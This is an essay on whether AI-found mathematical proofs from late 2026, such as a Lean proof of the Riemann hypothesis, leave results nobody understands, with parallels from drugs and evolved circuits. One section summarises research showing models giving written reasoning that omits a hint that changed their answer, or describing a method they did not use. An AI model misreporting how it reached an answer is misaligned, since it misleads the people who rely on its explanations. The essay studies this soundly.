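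Several such releases came within a week in late November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on the 20th, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September. Alpöge also released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day.

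Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine the same products of entries, but the permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but nobody knows an equally quick general method for the permanent. Valiant conjectured, roughly, that none exists. Both companies supplied Lean proofs, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers. But there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

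OpenAI released nine more papers on 24 November. In one, it claims that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 2.25 and that no method can do better. The main claims in that paper, and in another on a faster way to separate signals into frequencies, have Lean versions. According to therandomarchivist, in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, Google's research agent Cogentic released six papers the next day, on subjects such as factoring whole numbers. That makes 19 papers or proofs from three companies in six days. It is unknown how many of them anyone outside the companies has understood, and a few days would be too short for most.

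Private users are producing results too. The same light-hearted newsletter reports that a sixteen-year-old working with an OpenAI model had 168 entries in her public catalogue of results by 26 November. Lean had checked the stated results of 87 entries and parts of another 38. The remaining 43 had no formal proof.

The November papers may take less explaining than their number suggests. Root.cz reports that several of the new results in computer science share a framework from the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. If mathematicians can understand that framework, they will have part of the explanation for all of these results. This would count against the premise that every result needs a separate explanation.

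### Relying on a proof that perhaps nobody understands

The clearest example of debt so far is OpenAI's proof, in the October release, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Topologists can detect certain features of such a shape that look as if they come from smaller shapes of the same sort inside it. Roughly, the conjecture is that they always do. The proof covers CM abelian varieties, a family of unusually symmetric, many-dimensional relatives of the doughnut.

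The proof spares Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, a series of technical difficulties in his own research. He told the Financial Times that having the problem solved is good mathematically, but that he does not know whether anyone understands the proof even today, which puts everything in a very strange position. His remarks appear in two Russian summaries of the article, Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) and 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). According to the second, the proof was still unverified at the end of November.

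Kim is one person, and a specialist may understand more of the proof than he realizes. But he works close to the subject, and his case meets both conditions for intellectual debt, since he uses the result and knows of nobody who can explain it. Until the proof is verified, he can present his conclusions as conditional on it, as Li and Zhuang did.

In September, before the big release, 25 leading mathematicians published an open letter on the website of the Math and AI movement. AiF's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ* says that they included Fields Medal winners, while Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* says that all 25 had won the medal. The mathematicians argued that they and AI companies want different things. For mathematicians, solving a problem is a way to reach conceptual understanding. According to Vedomosti's summary, they warned that ideas conceived by AI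 will never come fully to life unless trained mathematicians develop them and work them into established theory, and that the human chain that passes knowledge from one mathematician to the next could break.

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers has a similar fear. According to The Decoder, he thinks that if fewer people spend years becoming experts, the literature could expand enormously within a decade or two without any human community truly understanding it. In the queue model, λ would rise while μ fell. Like the warning in the letter, this is a forecast, and paper counts from a single year cannot confirm it. Losing experts would also do harm that the backlog doesn't measure, because the field would lose its ability to explain older results.

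### Answers that mathematicians are glad to have

Other mathematicians value the new results as they stand. According to Vedomosti, Marcus du Sautoy says that AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died without knowing the answer. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London used an OpenAI model to do routine research work in a day that would previously have taken him weeks. He wrote on X that he increasingly acts as a conductor instead of the whole orchestra, The Decoder reports. Because both men remained involved in the work, they can probably explain its results more easily than proofs that come from a company's server.

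Despite his anger at the October release, Klainerman would like to use the model behind it on his own ideas. If it gave him an interesting proof, he would look for the essential ideas and try to develop them into a broader theory, which is the part of mathematics he enjoys most. He has a precedent for treating a first proof as a starting point. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such a formula by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Galois's theory changed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof.

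The same thing happened, much faster, with the unit distance proof. Sawin found a sharper version, and others applied the technique to a new problem. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claimed that the proof had inspired further work in both fields. An unexplained proof can therefore also speed up explanation, if it gives specialists an idea they would not otherwise have had.

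In the autumn of 2026, companies published proofs faster than outsiders could read them, at least in the weeks after each release. But the first premise is about results that enter use, and many of these proofs may never do so. Klainerman thinks OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is technically impressive but that people learn little about real fluids from it, because its flows are highly unphysical. Other researchers may therefore never build on it. Among the 372 families in the October release, the Hodge proof has a known user. Citations will show how many others find users, but mathematicians often take months to write a paper, and journals take longer to publish it.

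## Whether AI can do the explaining

The claim that the backlog will keep growing rests partly on the premise that explaining a result takes scarce human time. The best test of that premise so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude. He released it on 20 November 2026 as code that nobody could read. Within two weeks there was a version less than a hundredth as long, and mathematicians working with AI had written a six-page note, several guides and two expositions of more than a thousand pages each.

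The hypothesis is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how closely the number of primes follows a smooth estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero has a real part of 1/2, except the known zeros at the negative even numbers. If he was right, the estimate is about as accurate as it could be.

### Two weeks of shorter versions

Alpöge published a four-page statement with the code. He and Claude began the main work on 6 October, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). They made a breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods, and a day later they had proved the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Alpöge says that he set the direction but that Claude's mathematical ability far exceeded his own in the final stage. He also says that the proof uses methods outside his field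 that he doesn't fully understand, so he could not explain all of it himself.

The Lean organisations reported on 21 November that the proof was correct. They first confirmed that it proved the right statement. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that they could do this because Lean's main library already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had reviewed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file, and two independently written checkers accepted the proof on his machines, one in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three.

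| Date | What appeared | Length | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Lean proof by Alpöge and Claude | About 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files | A written account of the argument |
| 22 November | Second version of a guide by Michael Rubinstein | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 statements that a central step needs |
| 25 November | Compact rewrite by Luke Sernau, colleagues and Claude | About 76,000 lines, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines | A paper to go with the code |
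| 25 November | Readable rewrite by the same team | About 300,000 lines, or 477,000 with comments and blank lines | A paper to go with the code |
| By early December | Expositions by the rh-lean-roadmap project and by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | A full independent review by people |
| 2 December | Note by Olga Holtz | 6 pages | A proof of the inequality it relies on |

Many news reports said the proof would fill 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. Alpöge said on 23 November that this figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), but MeteoWeb (2026) describes the 250,000 pages as a real document that he chose not to release. Business Standard quotes him as saying, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He expected much of the code to turn out to be unnecessary.

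### Why deleting code achieved so little

Volunteers soon started a project called rh-trim to shrink the proof automatically. Their tools deleted code that the final theorem did not use, but ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this removed at most about 8 per cent and that the trimmed version never compiled.

A tool of this kind marks everything the final theorem uses, then everything those results use, and so on, and deletes whatever is left. It can't detect a step that is used but wasteful. Suppose a proof adds up the numbers from 1 to 100, one line per addition. Every line depends on the one before, so the tool deletes nothing. A mathematician could instead pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and get 5,050 with one multiplication. Nobody could reach this short proof by deleting lines from the long one, because the long one doesn't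 contain the idea of pairing.

The volunteers also found that the final argument made up only 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest built the tools that argument needed, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Most of the code was therefore necessary for the route Claude took, although that route was long.

The trimmed version may have failed because Lean proofs can depend on results they don't name. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, describes the command "simp", which simplifies a statement using every lemma with a certain tag. If a tool deletes or moves one of these lemmas, a proof in another file may stop working.

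Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, used a different method. He and Claude replaced the nested definitions with what they stood for, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument and let them see repetitions that had been many files apart. They simplified the argument, then packed it into definitions again. Some parts needed new arguments, and one of these let them drop everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory. The compact version is about 230 times shorter than the original, or about 150 times shorter if its comments and blank lines are counted. It compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented one.

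Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both rewrites, and the people involved mainly gave directions and suggestions. Other AI systems may be able to do similar work. A developer outside Anthropic told ITHome's readers that he had been rebuilding the proof with an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription. He said he had rebuilt about 70 per cent of it, in 35,000 lines, when Anthropic published. He had not finished, so nobody could check his version as a whole.

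The readable rewrite is about four times as long as the compact one. A shorter proof can be harder to read, because its author may have to add names, comments and intermediate steps to make it easier to follow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) uses the term "de Bruijn factor" for the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. In this case, two formal proofs of the same theorems differ in length by a factor of more than 200, so the ratio depends heavily on who or what wrote the code.

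### What people could read by December

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote his 265-page guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. He set out the argument in 15 steps in a later analysis, Root.cz reports. One of its central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. A nonzero whole number divisible by 1,024 must be at least 1,024 in size, so if another argument shows that a number divisible by 1,024 is smaller than 1,000, that number must be zero. The proof applies this reasoning to far more complicated objects built from elliptic curves and theta functions. If the primes were distributed more irregularly than the hypothesis allows, these objects would be too highly divisible for their size.

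Holtz, who teaches at Berkeley, called her note *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, and MeteoWeb describes its main result, a "fourth-power criterion". She takes a weighted sum over certain primes that measures how unevenly they are distributed. She samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, multiplies the sample at j⁴ by 4j³, and adds up the results. If, for every positive ε, the total stays below about T^(2+ε) as the cut-off T increases, the Riemann hypothesis must be true. This is because a zero away from the line would make the total oscillate, and some of the upward swings would exceed the limit.

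Holtz's six-page note, which she wrote with ChatGPT's help, explains why the inequality is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It is not a complete human proof, because readers still need the Lean proof or one of the long expositions to see why the inequality holds. But the note does give them a specific question to take to those longer documents, namely why the total stays so small.

A team in Zagreb worked on the hardest part. Its leader, Siniša Slijepčević, says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten readable accounts appeared within 24 hours of the release, but covered only the most accessible 15 to 20 per cent of the proof. The main technical idea, the construction of an object called a theta tower, was buried under many layers of code. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, and mathematicians wrote several hundred prompts to guide them. The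 team also recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the key steps. The code had not mentioned either of them, so recognising their results connected the proof to existing literature.

Slijepčević said that by early December mathematicians accepted the proof as correct and understood its key elements well. He thought a professional could now read and check all of it, but would probably need several years. He led one of the projects, so he may overstate how well people understand the proof. Root.cz says that AI played a large part in the long expositions and that nobody had yet completed a full independent review. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution.

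These accounts partly support the premise about human time and partly count against it. If each of the 300 prompts took five minutes, which is a guess, the mathematicians in Zagreb spent about 25 hours prompting for their exposition. One person would then need years to read the proof. At least for this proof, AI has greatly reduced the time needed to write an explanation, but it has reduced the time people need to absorb one by less.

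### From 49 pages to half a page

OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in which the zeros stay to the left of some fixed vertical line but need not all have real part 1/2. The paper was 49 pages. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante. He had earlier called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written.

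Half a page for a specialist presumably takes a lot of number theory for granted, so the true saving is probably smaller than a hundredfold. Even so, an estimate of the time needed to explain this result would have been far too high if it were based on the page count. Other people soon used and improved the result. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists a more direct Lean proof by Alex Kontorovich, refinements by other authors, and work by Murphy that uses OpenAI's version to prove facts about class numbers, another topic in number theory.

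A human expert shortened the quasi-Riemann proof, and Claude did most of the work of shortening the Riemann proof. Both proofs were originally far longer than they had to be. But a shortened proof can still be hard to understand, and cutting 99 per cent of the code reduced what a reader has to know by much less than that. Terence Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that connects distant parts of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof seemed to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years.

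### An unusually popular problem

The speed of these explanations is weak evidence of how quickly people would explain an ordinary result, because this was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic assigned its own researchers to the rewrite, and universities and volunteers competed to publish the first readable account. By contrast, experts have not yet checked many of the AI-generated proofs for Erdős's problems. AI systems could write an exposition of each proof, but it would help only if someone wanted to read it.

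People also began to build on the Riemann proof before anyone had reviewed all of it. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (Pintz, 2026) uses the "announced, Lean verified" result to draw a conclusion about a large class of other functions. Pintz needs only the statement of the theorem, not the method used to prove it. Strictly, he assumes the Lindelöf hypothesis, which follows from Riemann's, so his reasoning would still be valid if the proof failed.

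Axiom Math's extension depends more on how the proof works. On 29 November, nine days after the release, the company announced that it had adapted the method to Dedekind zeta functions, which play the same role for certain larger number systems. The next day an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and assumes exactly three outside results. Somebody still has to compare those three assumptions with the published theorems they are meant to represent. If they match, an AI company will have extended the method before any mathematician had read the original proof in full.

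Unlike Alpöge's proof, which was verified before it was readable, a rival proof was written for human readers, but nobody can be confident that it is right. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo of Stanford, who also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis. Vakil says that people wrote it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months examining it, and an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed, so many experts preferred to wait before giving an opinion. Lean users have begun to discuss how to formalise it.

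Understanding AI points out that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and had written hundreds of papers about its consequences. Mathematicians hope to learn new ideas from the proof, so most of its value to them depends on the explanation.

### When a machine's explanation repays the debt

An explanation reduces the debt only if it describes the result correctly and people can use it. Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, tried in August to read a paper by Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. He gave up after two hours and told Live Science that there was something in it, but it was too complicated and "wasn't human". According to Anthropic, an August paper on the zeta function began when Claude offered to write up its findings, and Claude also recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Alpöge and a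 colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied how the work related to earlier results.

Some mathematicians use AI to help them understand such papers. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales told Quanta that, instead of starting with the paper itself, he asks an AI system for the new ideas and the overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. If he succeeds, he has tested the explanation, because he probably couldn't have reconstructed the proof from a false or empty summary.

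*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with chess players that tested something similar under controlled conditions. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It had no human games to imitate, so it may have learned ideas that people do not have.

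The researchers looked for such ideas in the program's internal numbers. They compared the numbers along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along a worse line it had considered, and treated any pattern that was consistently stronger in the preferred lines as a candidate concept. They then kept only the concepts that passed two tests. To find out whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether this "student" then chose better moves in other positions of the same type. To find out whether a concept was new to people, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could represent it better than patterns from human games.

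Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for such positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The researchers didn't define the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from examples.

This is a better test of understanding than asking people whether an explanation makes sense, because the players had to apply the idea to positions they had not seen. But only four players took part, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. Each concept was also narrow, and the players were among the best in the world. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn something from an opaque system that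 its builders did not put there. It doesn't show that they could learn everything the system has found, or that less expert people could learn even one of these concepts.

A feeling of understanding is much less reliable evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may produce more while understanding less. They draw on research into the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overrate how well one understands everyday devices such as zips and locks. People lower their ratings after trying to explain how one works. They can also mistake knowledge available from others for their own, and Messeri and Crockett expect a similar mistake when the knowledge is in an AI system that answers fluently.

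They describe two further illusions. Scientists may believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or believe a tool has no point of view when it reflects the data and choices of its builders. Their article draws together existing research and includes no experiment on scientists who use AI, so it gives reasons to expect these illusions but doesn't measure how common they are.

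The warning applies to the accounts of the Riemann proof. A student could read Holtz's six-page note in an afternoon and think the proof was clear, although the note leaves out the hardest part. A teacher could test the student's understanding by asking for a step that isn't in the note, or by changing a condition and asking whether the argument still works. Kerr's practice and the grandmasters' last set of positions both include a check of this kind, which is missing when readers have only agreed with an explanation.

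### True of the result or true of the machine

Researchers call an AI system's explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the option in the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen reasons for the answer without learning that the hint had changed it.

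Another test had more favourable results. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. The researchers found systematic contradictions of this sort in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. The same Claude model did badly in the other test, because a model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave out what influenced its answer. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

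An explanation of an answer can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached it. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of its calculation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and then carrying the 1. That method correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but the model hadn't used it.

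For a mathematical result, the first kind of explanation is enough. Mathematicians want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can learn that from an exposition even if Claude found the proof by a different route. But if the exposition misdescribes Claude's search, they can't learn from that search how to find the next proof.

The distinction matters much more for a trained model in use. If a hospital asks why a model rated a patient as high-risk, a textbook account of risk factors may be medically correct but give staff no way to predict when the model will go wrong. The model may have relied on something else, such as which scanner took the image. An unfaithful explanation does not reduce the intellectual debt and may hide it, because the hospital's records will contain a reason beside every answer.

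### Who explains the explainer?

An AI system that explains a result is itself a large neural network that nobody can fully explain. One could therefore object that the debt has only moved from the result to the explainer. A second AI system could try to explain the first, but it would need an explanation too, and so would any system used to explain it.

This regress doesn't rule out explanations from machines, because it would then rule out human explanations too. Nobody can say in detail how a mathematician's brain arrives at an illuminating argument, yet students can follow the argument and judge it. They can judge a machine's explanation the same way, provided that they can check it without having to trust the machine.

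Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. Finding the two numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann proof for about six weeks, and one checker checked it in half an hour. The checker is also a different kind of program from Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts statistical AI models with Lean's literal and rigid rules, and notes that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. For correctness, then, the regress ends at a small program that people can inspect.

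Checking an explanation is harder. Readers can catch false claims in the long expositions by comparing the steps with statements that Lean has verified. But Lean cannot check whether an exposition has identified the ideas that matter. On 24 November, an accurate guide to the original code could have presented the material on Vandiver's conjecture as a necessary part of the proof. A day later, Sernau's team published a version without it. The guide would have described the first proof correctly but misled readers about why the theorem is true. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) raises the related question of how to decide whether two proofs of the same statement are really the same proof, which the kernel cannot settle either.

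Checking a proof can also take longer than finding it. If Slijepčević is right, one mathematician would need several years to check the whole Riemann proof, which took six weeks to find. A specialist could probably check Radziwiłł's half page in a day. The reply to the regress objection is therefore strong only when somebody can first make the explanation short. Slijepčević thinks a simpler and more elegant argument exists for the Riemann proof, and his team is using AI to look for one.

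Trained networks have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. The usual way to check an explanation is to change something inside the network and see whether its answer changes as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues did this, but they report that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations were incomplete. An AI system could run such tests on another model around the clock, and people could repeat the tests themselves instead of trusting its account. But each test covers only the inputs chosen for it, so the explanation could still fail on a patient unlike any of those in the tests.

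## How long explanations have taken in medicine and engineering design

Readable accounts of the Riemann proof appeared within days because the Lean files already contained every step. When a drug works, the steps happen inside the patient's body, and researchers have to discover them by experiment. Finding the explanation has taken a century or more for some of the most useful drugs and machines.

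| Result | First use | Explanation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712: Thomas Newcomen's engine pumps water out of a mine | 1824: Sadi Carnot finds what limits the work that heat can do. 1850–51: Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson develop the full theory. | 112 years to Carnot, about 139 to the full theory |
| General anaesthetics | 1846: a surgeon in Boston operates on a patient who has inhaled ether | Partial. By 2003, researchers had traced much of the effect of two injected drugs to one type of receptor. | 180 years so far for ether |
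| Aspirin | 1899: Bayer puts it on sale | 1971: John Vane finds what it blocks. 1995: a crystal structure shows how. | 72 years to Vane, 96 to the structure |
| Lithium for mania | 1949: John Cade reports that it calms his patients | None that specialists agree on | 77 years so far |

These cases are famous partly because their explanations took so long, so they are not typical. An explanation can also come before the treatment. Chemists designed imatinib, a leukaemia drug approved in 2001, to block an abnormal protein that researchers already knew was driving the disease.

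People also improved the steam engine long before they had a theory of it. Newcomen's engine cooled its cylinder with cold water at every stroke and then had to heat it again. In the 1760s James Watt realised how much steam this wasted and added a separate condenser, which cut fuel use by more than half. What Watt could not work out was how good an engine could ever become. Thermodynamics gives the limit:

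largest share of heat that can become work = 1 − (condenser temperature ÷ boiler temperature)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30°C (303 kelvin), the limit on efficiency is 19 per cent, but Newcomen's engines achieved less than 1 per cent. Engineers could also use the formula to work out what to change, since steam at 300°C raises the limit to 47 per cent. The formula applies to petrol engines and power stations too, so one theory explained many machines, including some that nobody had yet built.

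For most of their history, anaesthetists have relied on a rule they could not explain. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the more readily a substance dissolves in olive oil, the less of it an animal needs to lose consciousness. This rule predicted the strength of new anaesthetics. In 2003, researchers reported that the injected anaesthetics propofol and etomidate worked much less well on mice with one altered building block in a receptor for GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells. The result shows where the two drugs act, but not why quietening those cells causes unconsciousness.

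### Aspirin's explanation came in layers

Zittrain dates aspirin's discovery to 1897, when a Bayer chemist made it in pure form, and its explanation to 1995. Pharmacologists usually date the explanation to 1971, when Vane reported that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, signalling chemicals involved in pain, fever and inflammation. The later date fits a paper by Patrick Loll, Daniel Picot and Michael Garavito, who worked out the structure of the enzyme that makes prostaglandins after a close relative of aspirin had disabled it. Both dates are defensible, because Vane found what aspirin does in the body and the later paper helped show how it disables the enzyme.

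Vane's discovery explains why one drug relieves three symptoms and why it can damage the stomach, since prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. In 1975, Gerald Roth and Philip Majerus found that aspirin permanently attaches a small chemical group to the enzyme. Platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, can't replace a disabled enzyme as most cells can, so one dose affects them for the rest of their lives, up to about ten days. Doctors can therefore use small daily doses to prevent heart attacks, and they know why a patient may have to stop taking aspirin a week before an operation. The 1995 structure shows that the attached group sits in a narrow channel and keeps out the enzyme's raw material.

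In 1991, biologists found a second form of the enzyme that is more active in inflamed tissue. Drug companies designed medicines to block only that form and spare the stomach. One of them, rofecoxib, went on sale in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The explanation was good enough to design the drug, but it did not lead Merck to prevent the drug's worst side effect.

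How long aspirin's intellectual debt lasted depends on what people wanted to know. It took 72 years to explain why the drug upsets the stomach and 96 to show how it fits the enzyme.

### How many approved drugs lack an explanation

Databases of approved drugs provide the closest thing to a measured backlog of unexplained treatments. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) start from reports that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule, usually a protein, through which a drug produces its effect) and that up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism of action.

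To shorten the list, the researchers then used a program that compared each drug's chemical structure with those of compounds whose targets were known, and predicted a target from the resemblance. In most cases, a literature search found a published report of the target that was missing from the common databases. That left only 13 drugs approved in the United States with no known target. For seven drugs from around the world, laboratory tests confirmed a predicted target that nobody had reported. Much of the apparent backlog therefore came from incomplete records. Zittrain's public balance sheet would have the same problem unless someone checked whether each "unexplained" result had already been explained.

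A count of drugs without a known target can also understate the debt, because knowing the target is only part of an explanation. Modafinil has a known binding site, but its label still gives the mechanism as unknown. Within hours, many antidepressants block the protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, but patients usually take weeks to feel better.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2012 count by the same rules, so it is not known whether the share has risen or fallen. *Exploring DrugCentral* lists 724 protein targets for 1,905 drugs but does not count the drugs that lack one. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* (Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025) describes another database, with about 4,000 approved drugs, and notes that such drugs usually have mechanism information. Subtracting 1,905 from 4,000 would not give the number of unexplained drugs,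 because the two databases select drugs differently and some drugs, such as an antacid that neutralises stomach acid, have a simple explanation but no protein target.

There is some reason to expect the share of unexplained drugs to fall among new drugs. According to *Exploring DrugCentral*, between 12 and 17 new targets appear each year, and antibodies are becoming more common relative to small molecules. Companies generally make an antibody to bind a chosen protein, so they know its target from the start. But older drugs can remain unexplained. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s. How it works is still unclear. Even if the share falls, the number of unexplained drugs could rise if enough new drugs come into use.

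### A circuit with parts that seemed to do nothing

Machines designed by people are usually easier to explain than drugs, which act on bodies that nobody designed. Engineers limit how the parts of a circuit affect one another, as they do in software, and they can't design the circuit without an explanation of how it works. A search program can produce a circuit without one, because it needs only a way to score each attempt.

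Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, reports what happened when he left out the engineers' restrictions. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used 100 cells in a corner of a chip whose connections software can change. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly. The circuit had no clock to time them with, and many people thought it could not be done.

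A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it was connected. The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and measured how much the average output differed between the two pitches. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by mixing the better strings and flipping two or three bits in each. Thompson ran 5,000 rounds in two to three weeks while he worked on something else. By about round 4,100 the circuit worked without visible error.

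To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them one by one at a constant value and left each fixed if the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it. Yet when he fixed one cell whose output was not connected to anything, the circuit worked much worse. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. Designers of digital circuits normally suppress such effects, but the search program scored only the output and so did not penalise them.

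Thompson could explain why the circuit was sensitive to temperature. It could measure time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with heat. It worked across the range of about ten degrees in which the search had run, but was unsteady at 23.5°C and 43°C. He also loaded the best string onto a different part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. A hundred more rounds of search produced a circuit that worked perfectly there.

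In a longer analysis published in 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell traced much of the behaviour to a few feedback loops, but they could not explain how the circuit measured time. It appeared to be inactive during part of each wave, yet its response almost immediately afterwards depended on how long that part had lasted. Three years after the search, Thompson could still only partly explain the 32 cells, although he could test them as often as he liked.

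### Radio chips with random-looking shapes

Radio chips use metal shapes to guide, split and combine signals. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that designers usually begin with a standard layout and adjust its dimensions, which takes a lot of time or experience. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, a 2024 paper by Karahan, Liu and colleagues from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, reverses this process. The designer first specifies how much of a signal entering at each connection should leave at each of the others. A neural network then estimates, much faster than a full simulation, how a candidate shape would behave, and a search program uses these estimates to find a suitable shape within minutes.

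The metal doesn't have to form familiar lines and loops. For example, a grid of 16 by 16 squares, each either metal or bare, has 2²⁵⁶ possible shapes, or about 10⁷⁷. The group demonstrated the method on several passive structures and on complete broadband circuits. Sengupta said the shapes look random and achieve performance that was previously out of reach. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," he added in a press release reprinted by Wireless Design Online (2025).

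He probably did not mean that the shapes behave in ways physics cannot account for. Engineers can use the equations of electromagnetism, known since the nineteenth century, to simulate any of these shapes or to see what happens when one square of metal is missing. They lack an explanation of which part of the shape does what, which would let people design the next one themselves. This debt is milder than the one for lithium, because a good simulation can already predict many of the failures an explanation would help people foresee.

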